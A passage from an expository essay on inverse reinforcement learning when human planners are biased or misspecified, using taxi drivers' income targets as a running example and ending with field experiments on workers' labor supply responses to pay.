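*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which mistakes about the planner are harmless. An assumed planner f is robust to the actual planner g if, whenever f(R′) = g(R), the inferred reward function R′ is equivalent to the true one, R. The definition also requires that f lead to an equivalent reward function when f is the actual planner, and that g never produce behavior that f rules out.

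Two reward functions, R and R′, are equivalent in the stricter sense if they rank all possible policies in the same order, and in the looser sense if they agree on which policies are best.

| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The wrong β | Any process that sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often |

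A Boltzmann learner can therefore identify the better option under O'Briant's "wind", where a driver takes it equally often whether it is better by $1 or by $50. But if he takes it 85 percent of the time and the learner assumes that σ is $15, the learner will infer a difference of $26 in both cases. This leads it to misrank other plans. For example, it would give up one $50 opportunity to keep two $1 opportunities, which it values at $52 in total.

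The guarantee doesn't cover the rule-follower. On a $32 day, he would be better off working 8.5 hours, but he always goes home after 7.5. His most frequent action in that situation is the wrong one, and one such situation voids the guarantee. The guarantee for Boltzmann rationality therefore allows for carelessness, but not for a bias strong enough to make the worse choice the usual one.

Neither planner in the table tolerates any error in the discount rate or the transition function. But these results only classify two reward functions as equivalent or not, so a slightly wrong answer counts the same as a disastrous one.

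### How a small error can have a large effect

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance. To compare two reward functions, they remove the differences that can't affect how policies rank, scale what remains of each function to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rank every policy identically, and 1 means they are exact opposites. An assumed planner is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one.

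They prove that if a planner is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward cause small changes in behavior, arbitrarily small deviations from it can lead to errors close to the maximum of 1. Boltzmann rationality is continuous, so the result applies to it. For example, if β is 1, a driver for whom driving on is worth 0.02 drives on 50.5 percent of the time, and one for whom it is worth −0.02 does so 49.5 percent of the time. These preferences are opposites, but an error of one percentage point in the model of a driver's behavior is enough to make us infer one when he has the other.

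Skalse and Abate also show that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or just under. They call reward functions this far apart nearly orthogonal, although their formula puts the angle at 60 degrees. The proof uses rewards that cancel out. Suppose a learner assumes that a driver counts a reward one step later at 99 percent of its value. The learner can't distinguish a driver who cares only about fares from one who also receives $9,900 for arriving in Queens and pays $10,000 on his next step, because the payment counts as exactly $9,900 when he arrives. But if the driver actually counts later rewards at 98 percent, the payment counts as only $9,800, and each visit to Queens is worth an extra $100 to him. With larger canceling rewards, a smaller error in the discount rate would have the same effect. An equivalent result holds for errors in the transition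 function.

Nobody thinks that drivers receive $9,900 for arriving in Queens, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a researcher may avoid the problem by ruling out such reward functions. Buchholz and colleagues in effect did this by allowing only money and a cost of time. But this works only if the true reward function is among those that remain, and their model excludes income targets.

Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, measured how much such errors matter for New York taxis. The model includes an unrecorded influence on the supply of cabs that persists over time, and researchers usually assume a simple formula for how it changes. Chen estimated the drivers' utility by a method that doesn't need the formula, then varied the formula and recalculated the elasticity of hours with respect to a temporary wage change. The elasticity moved by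 up to 77 percent for weekday drivers and 43 percent for weekend drivers. A 77 percent change would take an elasticity of 0.5 to about 0.12 or 0.88. These are the largest changes that any alternative formula could cause, not typical ones, but they show that a correct account of what drivers value doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast of what they will do.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, they can construct, for any record of behavior, a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person's behavior differs from the learner's model only at the exact actions in the record. They think such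 a person is unlikely to exist.

They then prove that the error is limited under two conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the record best. The other, strong log-concavity, concerns how the probability of each action changes with the assumed reward. As the numbers in the reward function move in any direction, the logarithm of that probability must curve downward by at least some amount c. Then, on average,

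squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between assumed and actual behavior

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

For example, suppose a learner has to infer only the value a driver places on continuing to drive, and knows it is between −2 and 2. With β at 1, c is about 0.105. If the true value is 2, the model predicts that the driver will go home 12 percent of the time, but a mild habit raises this to 15 percent. The gap is 0.0042, so the formula limits the error to 0.28. The learner infers 1.73, an error of 0.27. If the driver instead follows a rigid rule and always goes home, the gap is 2.13 and the formula limits the error only to something over 6, which rules nothing out because the whole range is 4 wide.

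The second condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the learner must infer two numbers, how much the driver values money and how much he minds the work. If both are higher, he may be exactly as likely to go home as before. The probability then doesn't curve downward as the two numbers rise together, so the condition fails for any single decision to stop or continue. Hong and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough. One such condition might require only that the record as a whole determine both numbers, which it might if the driver's hours and earnings varied enough.

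Their experiments also inferred one number at a time. In simulated grid worlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal of unknown value. The researchers made some agents shortsighted and others overconfident that they would move where they intended. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown number was the position of the landing pad. Ten people played, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner models of behavior progressively closer to this imitation. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved. This is good evidence that ordinary biases need not be disastrous when only one number is unknown, but drivers' values are more complicated than a single number.

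The two sets of theorems are compatible because they measure error differently. For the drivers who value driving on at 0.02 and −0.02, Hong and colleagues would count an error of 0.04, while Skalse and Abate would count a complete reversal. Each wrong decision by the learner leaves the driver almost no worse off, which favors Hong and colleagues' measure. But a program that plans every shift from the inferred reward would make the wrong choice about driving on every time. Skalse and Abate object to the simpler measure for this reason, and also point out that several reward functions usually fit a record of behavior equally well.

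The results on discount rates are also compatible. Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the discount rate causes a limited gap in behavior if rewards have a maximum. That condition excludes the huge canceling rewards in Queens. But the limit on the gap can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounting at 98 percent when the learner assumes 99, their formula limits the gap only to 200, almost a hundred times the gap for the rigid rule.

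*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner observing an expert whose behavior doesn't quite match the expert's own reward function but does match a nearby one. The inferred reward function then works in new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation errors. That is enough for copying a skilled driver, but not for correcting a driver's mistakes. The flexible learner's plan for the $36 day served the rule-follower no better than his own habit did.

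### What an algorithm calls a taxi driver's preferences

Researchers have applied IRL to real taxi records, though mostly to study how drivers look for passengers. *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses location records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, for 2014 and 2016. It divides the city into 1,158 squares and the day into five-minute intervals, which makes about 330,000 states. In each state, a driver without a passenger can stay or move to one of the eight neighboring squares.

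The reward function is a weighted sum of ten features, and the researchers call the weights the driver's preferences. Four features describe the driver's routine: how often he visits a place, how far it is from his home, and how close the time is to his usual start and finish. The other six include the number of pickups in the area, the average length of trips from there, the traffic, and the distances to the train station and the airport.

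The algorithm requires drivers who have settled on a nearly optimal strategy, so Pan and colleagues selected the 3,000 with the highest hourly earnings each month. From the drivers selected in both months being compared, they took the 200 whose earnings had risen the most and 200 whose earnings had hardly changed. Over periods longer than three months, the improving drivers' weights on pickups, trip time and traffic changed significantly, while their weights on personal routine did not. The other group's weights stayed the same. One improving driver, whom the researchers call John, increased his earnings from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour between July and December 2016. He had started looking for morning passengers in busier areas, and his inferred preference for areas with many pickups became stronger.

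John probably wanted money all along and learned where to find passengers, rather than developing a taste for crowds. The model can't represent a driver who doesn't yet know the city, so what he learned appears as a change in what he wants. The improving drivers also fit the algorithm's assumption badly, since they haven't settled on a strategy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling people's mistakes assume that behavior stays fixed over time, and tries to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning.

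We can't use these weights to tell whether Shenzhen drivers have income targets either. The state includes the place and the time but not the money a driver has made so far, so a driver with 50 yuan and one with 500 are in the same state if they are on the same corner at the same time. If drivers did go home after reaching a target, the algorithm could account for this only through other features, such as closeness to home. The weights are best understood as a summary of where successful drivers search, which is useful for training new drivers.

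Adding income to the model doesn't show why income affects a driver's choices. *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks* (2025) includes earned income when predicting whether a driver will accept a request. For one driver who declined, income weighed strongly against accepting, and the paper's explanation is that he had already earned enough and the fare was too low. A driver who stops out of habit could produce the same pattern even if he didn't think he had earned enough.

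Missing information in the records can also make a sensible choice look like a mistake or a strange preference. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people often act on information that nobody recorded, which can make the inferred rewards misleading. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. For a cabdriver who goes home at 4:45 p.m., the change might be adding that a partner was waiting for the cab. A small change makes missing information a plausible explanation, but it doesn't prove that the driver had that information.

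The opposite error is to assume that a person noticed everything in the record. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers with limited attention who steer around cones and parked cars on a road with patches of ice. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary IRL model, which assumes that drivers see everything. They gave it the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving over ice. If a driver failed to notice the ice, this model could explain the route only by a fondness for ice, impatience or random error.

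Some uses of IRL don't depend on getting these explanations right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route choice that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Someone who asks for directions usually wants a route like the ones other travelers choose, so the program mostly needs to imitate those travelers well. But a driver who asks when to go home may want to know whether his usual answer is a mistake, and a program that only imitates him will give him that same answer.

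## Inferring the bias and the reward together

Both learners that misinterpreted the rule-follower's behavior assumed a fixed planner. The natural remedy is to treat the planner as unknown and estimate it from the same record as the reward function. If the driver stops at $240 out of habit, the program could then infer the habit and account for it when estimating what he wants.

Inferring the bias and the reward together is hard because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. The committed driver from the earlier examples counts later money at only 80 percent of its value and, without a target, goes home after 6.4 hours at $30 an hour. Another driver has no such bias but finds the work more tiring, with θ at about 4.69 instead of 3.75. He works the same hours at every wage, because hours depend only on θ/φ, where φ is the fraction at which a driver counts later money.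 An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely will still think so after ten thousand shifts. But only the first driver would be better off working eight hours at $30.

### Four explanations of the $240 driver

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. In their notation, a pair of planner p and reward function R fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

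Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. A person's behavior therefore can't rule out any reward function, just as no record can rule out targets that move freely in Blow and Crawford's first proposition.

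Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit any policy. The table applies them to the driver who always goes home at $240, alongside the rule-follower. The last column gives the shift a helper would plan for him at $36 an hour after inferring each reward function.

| Explanation | What he values | How he chooses | Planned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | Money and rest | Goes home at $240 out of habit | 9.6 hours |
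| Rational | One point each time he does what he in fact does | Takes the action worth most | 6.7 hours |
| Anti-rational | Minus one point each time he does what he in fact does | Takes the action worth least | Home after the first trip |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Any length |

All four predict the same behavior on every day, including days with wages nobody has seen yet. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes no choice, and an observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching someone who acts optimally in enough different environments. New environments don't help here, because a planner can produce any behavior in them too.

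The rule-follower has the kind of planner that the indifferent explanation describes, though that explanation may look silly. If he stops at $240 purely out of habit, he would do so whether he valued money, rest or nothing at all, so we can't infer his values from his hours. We say he wants money and rest because we assume people do.

A cautious helper can't avoid the problem by choosing a compromise. Suppose a plan is worth v to the driver, on a scale where the best plan is worth 1 and the worst −1. If his values are the exact opposite, the same plan is worth −v. The plan therefore falls short of the best one by 1 − v under the first set of values and by 1 + v under the opposite set. These shortfalls add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

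Averaging the candidate reward functions does not help either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) assumes the planner is known and takes the center of the set of reward functions that fit the behavior. When the planner is unknown, the set contains every reward function and its negative, so its center is zero, which describes a driver who values nothing.

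### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. An observer can use this measure as a prior by halving a pair's probability for every extra bit.

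Their argument starts from the simplest pair that fits the driver's behavior, whatever that pair is. A program containing this pair can generate the driver's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. With a few more instructions, it can turn the policy into any of the three extreme pairs. To get the rational pair, for example, it gives a point to whatever action the policy chooses and adds the instruction "take the action with the most points". The shortest program for each extreme pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the simplest pair.

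The same reasoning applies to a driver with reversed values. If a planner and a reward function fit the observed driver's behavior, so do their negatives, which describe a driver who wants the opposite but chooses as if he had the original values. A short instruction to flip both signs converts either pair into the other, so neither pair's description can be much longer than the other's.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs millions of digits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as flipping a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. They admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

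The results also show only that the extreme pairs are close to the simplest pair, so the intended pair could still be simpler than they are. If the intended pair were the simplest and the extreme ones were 20 bits longer, an observer using this prior would favor the intended pair over each of them by about a million to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They point out that the intended pair has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases would have to include details like these. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a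 simple method of inferring values from behavior despite centuries of trying.

One objection is that all this shows only that the intended pair is complex. Human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might compare options with goals, as people seem to do. The extreme pairs, which have to generate the behavior first, would then contain the intended pair plus some extra instructions. Physics also looks complicated, and physicists could in principle "explain" the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

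A reasonable reply is that the intended pair for the rule-follower determines both his hours and how much he loses by his habit each day. A program that produces both will usually be longer than one that produces only the hours, unless there is a short way to calculate the losses from the hours, and nobody knows of one. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because better predictions help to choose between physical theories, while here the observer can already predict everything the driver will do.

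This leaves the conjecture plausible but unproven. But the result about reversed values doesn't depend on it, and that result alone means an observer can't rely on simplicity to tell what a person wants from what the person dreads. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the observer also counts computing time, or requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, Armstrong and Mindermann can still construct unwanted pairs that do well.

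### Whether the strange explanations matter in practice

The theorem might seem to be of only philosophical interest. Economists don't believe that taxi drivers are trying to ruin themselves and failing, a programmer could rule out the three extreme pairs with a line of code, and most people can usually tell what their friends want.

Ruling out three pairs still leaves many similar ones, such as one in which the driver is rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people who agree about each other's motives must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which values and ways of choosing count as reasonable.

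Programmers often put such assumptions into their systems without noticing. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, gives the example of a company that wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. The programmers label some posts as clickbait, train a network on them, look at its mistakes and correct the labels. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so every label contains a judgment about other people's preferences. This can work well as long as the programmers and the users make the same assumptions.

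There is no shared assumption about income targets that a program could use. It could learn that a driver who stops at $240 is making a mistake, or that he dislikes falling short, depending on which economists labeled his behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

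A company that only wants to predict when drivers will stop doesn't need to separate their biases from their preferences. Rawat and Rust note that statistical models can summarize behavior without assuming that anyone is rational, but that such models can't be used to judge whether a new policy makes people better off.

### Assuming the form of the bias

The simplest way around the theorem is to allow only a short list of biases. Evans and colleagues allowed false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the bias that made Alice put off her task. Their program models many possible people, each with particular tastes, beliefs, degree of discounting and level of random error, and uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable each one is given the observed actions.

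The method was tested on simulated people walking through a small town to find lunch. One of them sets off toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. If he had wanted donuts from the start, he could have gone to a nearer branch of the same store.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 to him on arrival, while the cafe is worth 4 on arrival and another 14 one step later, when he feels good about his choice. He discounts a reward d steps away to 1/(1 + d) of its value. At the start, the cafe is five steps away and worth 4/6 + 14/7, or about 2.7, while the nearer donut store is three steps away and worth 10/4, or 2.5, so he heads for the cafe. Three steps later, the cafe is two steps away and worth about 4.8, but the second donut store is one step away and worth 5, so he gives in and goes there.

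This person is naive, meaning he doesn't foresee that he will change his mind. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee it and take a longer route to avoid the donuts. Both routes are evidence of a plan that differs from that of someone who simply prefers donuts or vegetables. The program infers that the naive walker either acts very erratically or values the cafe more, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

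If the program doesn't assume he knows the town, other explanations become possible. He may not have known the nearer donut store was open. Someone who takes the long route and ends up at the cafe may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's judgments. They first showed 120 people the two routes, along with earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, and asked them to rate several explanations. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive route and to avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier trips. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also rated those explanations above temptation.

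In the last experiment, the walker went to the donut store twice and to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 59 percent that he preferred the cafe, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that he preferred donuts. Of the 50 human judges, 27 (54 percent) chose the cafe. The experiment therefore shows that many people will look past the most frequent choice, but the result is too close to an even split to show that most people would.

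Agreement with human judges is also limited evidence that the program is right. If people share normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a program that copies those assumptions will match their judgments whether or not the assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

The method separates values from biases by assuming that people go wrong only through hyperbolic discounting, false beliefs and random error. Some drivers probably do give in to the temptation to quit early, but the method can detect this only if their behavior reveals a plan before they abandon it. The walker reveals his plan by passing the nearer donut store. A driver who means to work eight hours but quits after 6.4 behaves the same for the first six hours as one who always meant to work 6.4. Habits and targets aren't among the assumed errors, so the program would have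 to attribute the $240 driver's behavior to something else.

### When the discounting is already known

Even if an observer knew exactly how a driver discounts the future, the driver's behavior could still reveal too little about his values to identify the best plan for him, as Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

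Under exponential discounting, each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that this is the only kind of discounting that never makes a person reverse an earlier plan merely because time has passed. They illustrate such a reversal under hyperbolic discounting with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks attractive. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

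His choice depends on how he deals with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person joins but then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate define a version of Boltzmann rationality for each type.

A second naive person could get a pleasure worth 19 from joining but suffer a discomfort of 40 as soon as he is at the gym, whether he exercises or goes home. The costs and benefits of exercise are as before. When he decides whether to join, the discomfort counts as only 20, which exactly offsets the difference between his feelings about joining and the first person's. Once he is at the gym, the discomfort doesn't affect his choice because it is the same for both actions. He therefore joins, exercises and goes home as often as the first person.

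Without discounting, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 to the first person and 19 − 40 − 16 + 30 = −7 to the second. A good adviser would tell the first person to exercise and the second to stay away from gyms, but could not use any record of their visits to tell the two apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that a rival like this exists for every reward function in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps. The only exception is when the adviser discounts the first step of delay by exactly as much as the person does. For ordinary exponential discounting, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result, in which behavior determines the reward only up to amounts that depend on the state. Those amounts cancel out if the adviser uses the person's own discount rate. But an adviser presumably wants to free a hyperbolic discounter from his changes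 of mind, and so has to use a different rate from his.

The second person's tastes are odd. A researcher could exclude them by assuming that only money and effort matter, as with the canceling payments in Queens. For taxi drivers, that assumption would again exclude any satisfaction from reaching a target.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid relying on a list of biases. They trained a neural network planner to learn from data how people get from rewards to actions. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that some assumptions were unavoidable, and asked how few they needed.

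They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This lets the network combine evidence from many tasks, but it doesn't rule out a person who consistently does the opposite of what he wants. So they added one of two assumptions. In one version, the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses that planner to infer the rewards in the rest. In the other version, the learner assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

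The people were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal. The others were shortsighted, were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each agent also had a variant that made random errors. The learner was given 8,000 examples of behavior, and in the version with known rewards, it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

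Shah and colleagues then measured what percentage of the agent's maximum reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards. The table shows averages over the six agents of each kind.

| Planner | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
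| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network learned without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safest approach when the learner didn't know what kind of agent it was watching. But for agents that made no random errors, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the biased agents still eventually reached the best square, which was enough to show where it was.

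They also found that the network planned poorly. Replacing it with an exact calculation raised the result for an optimal agent from about 87 to 98 percent. They conclude that the loss from poor planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is fair for agents without random errors, where the exact calculation did best even though it ignored their biases. When biased agents also made random errors, the exact calculation did much worse than either learned planner, so the conclusion is too pessimistic for them.

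The fifth row matters most here. Without a near-optimal start, the learner inferred rewards that were almost worthless, and the figure was the same for every agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on what the agent had done. Yet this version predicted behavior best. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that started near-optimal. The planner had apparently learned the behavior itself and left nothing for the reward function to explain, much like the indifferent pair. The theorem's strange explanations therefore do occur in practice, and they can't be detected by checking how well the learner predicts behavior.

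For taxi drivers, the assumption of near-optimality would lead a learner to mistake a habit for a value. On ordinary days the rule-follower loses only about $2, so he is close to optimal by his own values. But he is even closer to optimal under the flexible learner's reward function, in which he needs $240 and little more, so a learner that assumes people are nearly optimal will choose that reward function.

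Knowing the rewards in some tasks would be more useful. If two routes take a passenger to the same place for the same fare, the driver presumably wants the faster one, so his choice of route could show how well he plans. But Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks. A driver who chooses routes well may still decide badly when to go home. To study that decision, we would need some evenings on which we already knew when he wanted to stop.

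### Inferring what a driver overlooks

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* extends the assumption of known rewards to the whole reward function and infers which things a person tends to overlook. In its model, a driver picks a few objects on the road to keep in mind, weighing how much each one helps him plan against a fixed penalty on attention. He also has biases toward or against attending to certain kinds of object. For example, a driver from southern California may habitually ignore ice.

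The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 short trips each. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that a simulated driver usually pays attention to it whatever his bias, so the bias is hard to infer from his behavior. In a more realistic simulator, based on recorded traffic scenes, they recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. They did not test the method on people, and they left inferring the rewards along with the biases to future work.

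We can safely assume that people driving want to arrive and not to crash, but we can't be as sure what a cabdriver wants when he stops work. If we assumed that he had neoclassical values, we could explain his quitting early on a $36 day as a failure to notice how well the evening was paying. But we would explain a loss-averse driver's quitting early in the same way, because we would already have assumed that targets aren't values.

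*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates both what people value and how burdensome they find gathering information, including in problems where they have to decide when to stop. To separate the two, it assumes that people give a decision exactly as much attention as is worthwhile. A driver who loses $2 on an ordinary day by stopping at $240 may then be choosing well, if he would give up more than $2 to avoid working out the best time to stop. The assumption is plausible for small losses but less so for a $16 loss on an obviously unusual day, when a driver who still kept the rule would appear to find thinking very burdensome.

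### Limiting how large the mistakes can be

Another approach is to limit how large a person's mistakes can be without describing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this for several people who pursue the same goal imperfectly. The researcher states how far each person may fall short of the best possible result, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with those limits.

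This works for the rule-follower only if we set the right limit. Suppose we observe him at $25, $28, $32 and $36 an hour, and consider neoclassical values with ν = 1 and an unknown θ. If we allow him to lose up to $20 a day, θ must lie between about 3.6 and 3.9, which includes the true value of 3.75. If we allow only $5, no value of θ fits, and we would have to conclude that he doesn't have neoclassical values. The flexible learner's reward function fits under both limits, because by its standard the rule-follower loses almost nothing. A strict limit therefore leaves only the wrong answer, while a generous one leaves both the right and the wrong answer. To choose a suitable limit, we would have to know how much he loses by following his habit, and we can't know that without knowing his values.

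A researcher could also assume that mistakes fade with experience, so that whatever survives the kind of learning studied in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is closer to what people want. Thakral and Tô found that income affected stopping more among experienced New York drivers than among new ones, so this assumption would count the response to income as a value. But drivers learn only from mistakes they can notice. A driver who goes home when he could have earned a little more doesn't find out what the next hour would have paid, so he may keep the habit for years.

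## Gathering evidence that work records do not contain

The people who sell the magazine *Situation Sthlm* on the streets of Stockholm are mostly homeless or precariously housed. In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) used a year of electronic sales records to relate the sellers' daily hours to their hourly earnings, much as Camerer and colleagues had done with taxi drivers' trip sheets. They found an elasticity of about −1, as if the sellers stopped work each day once they had earned a fixed sum. They then raised the pay of randomly chosen sellers, and those sellers sold more magazines.

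Most of the −1 was division bias. The pay rise showed this more convincingly than any correction to the old records could have. A coin toss decided who got the rise, so who got it did not depend on the sellers' health, the weather or errors in the recorded hours.

### Raising pay at random

Sellers normally keep 40 kronor per copy. The bonus added 10 kronor for each copy paid for through Swish, a mobile payment system that handles about 80 percent of sales. A staff member tossed a coin in front of each of 109 sellers. The 56 who got heads received the bonus on the October issue, and the other 53 received it on the November issue.

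If every copy had earned the bonus, a seller who wanted a fixed monthly income would have sold 20 percent fewer copies. Sellers with the bonus instead sold about 21 percent more than the others, or about 23 copies above the others' average of 111. They also seemed to work about 40 percent longer, but Ekman and colleagues measured hours from the first to the last Swish payment of the day, and the bonus gave sellers a reason to take more payments by Swish.

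The size of the effect is uncertain. Without the largest seller, the estimated increase falls to about 12 copies, with a standard error of 8. The true effect could therefore be zero, but it is very unlikely to be the drop of about 20 copies that a fixed target would cause. The November group responded much less to its bonus, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The sellers knew about the bonus before they started work, so a seller who aims for what he expects to earn could have raised his target on the first day. The experiment therefore counts against the rigid rule-follower but not against the loss-averse or committed worker. If targets took a few days to rise, sales should have dipped at first. The estimate for the first week is 3 extra copies, with a range from 6 fewer to 12 more, which is too wide to show whether sales dipped.

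Random raises have had similar effects elsewhere. In *Uber vs. Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall offered randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston the chance to pay a fixed fee, like the lease on a taxi, instead of Uber's usual commission on each fare. The drivers' response implied a labor supply elasticity of about 1.2, which suggests that income targets had little effect on how much they worked. But many drivers who would have gained from the lease turned it down.

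Suppose Uber takes 25 percent of fares and the lease costs $100 a week. A driver who takes the lease saves $50 in a week with $600 in fares and loses $25 in a week with $300. If both kinds of week are equally common, the lease earns him an average of $12.50 a week, but if he counts losses double, the good and bad weeks cancel out and he has no reason to take it. According to Ekman and colleagues, the Boston researchers attribute the refusals to loss aversion about the fixed fee. So the same drivers can look neoclassical when they choose their hours and loss-averse when they choose a contract. An observer who measured their loss aversion from the contracts and used it to model their hours would predict income targets that the drivers don't seem to have.

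In an experiment with 42 Swiss bicycle messengers, *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?*, Fehr and Goette (2007) raised the messengers' commission by 25 percent. They also tested each messenger's loss aversion separately by observing which lotteries he was willing to play, which delivery records could not have shown. With the higher commission, the messengers worked longer but put in less effort per hour. The lower effort could be tiredness from the extra hours, but the effect on a messenger's revenue also depended on how loss-averse he had been in the lotteries, as reference dependence predicts and tiredness by itself does not.

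### Two days of extra pay in an Indian market

*Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply* (Andersen, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a much larger raise. The researchers paid market vendors in Shillong, India, to keep a tally of their customers, which took almost no effort. A vendor received 10, 30 or 60 rupees for each hour he was at his stall and handed in the tally. Vendors usually earned around 10 rupees an hour, so the offer multiplied their hourly pay by two, four or seven. It lasted two days and went to 138 randomly chosen vendors out of 250.

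On the first day, the vendors worked no longer than usual. On the second, each 10 rupees of extra hourly pay added eight or nine minutes to a working day of about 8.4 hours. To check whether vendors had doubted at first that they would be paid, Andersen and colleagues compared vendors who started early with others who started after the first group had received its money. They found the same delay in both groups. Telling vendors two days ahead instead of the evening before made no difference.

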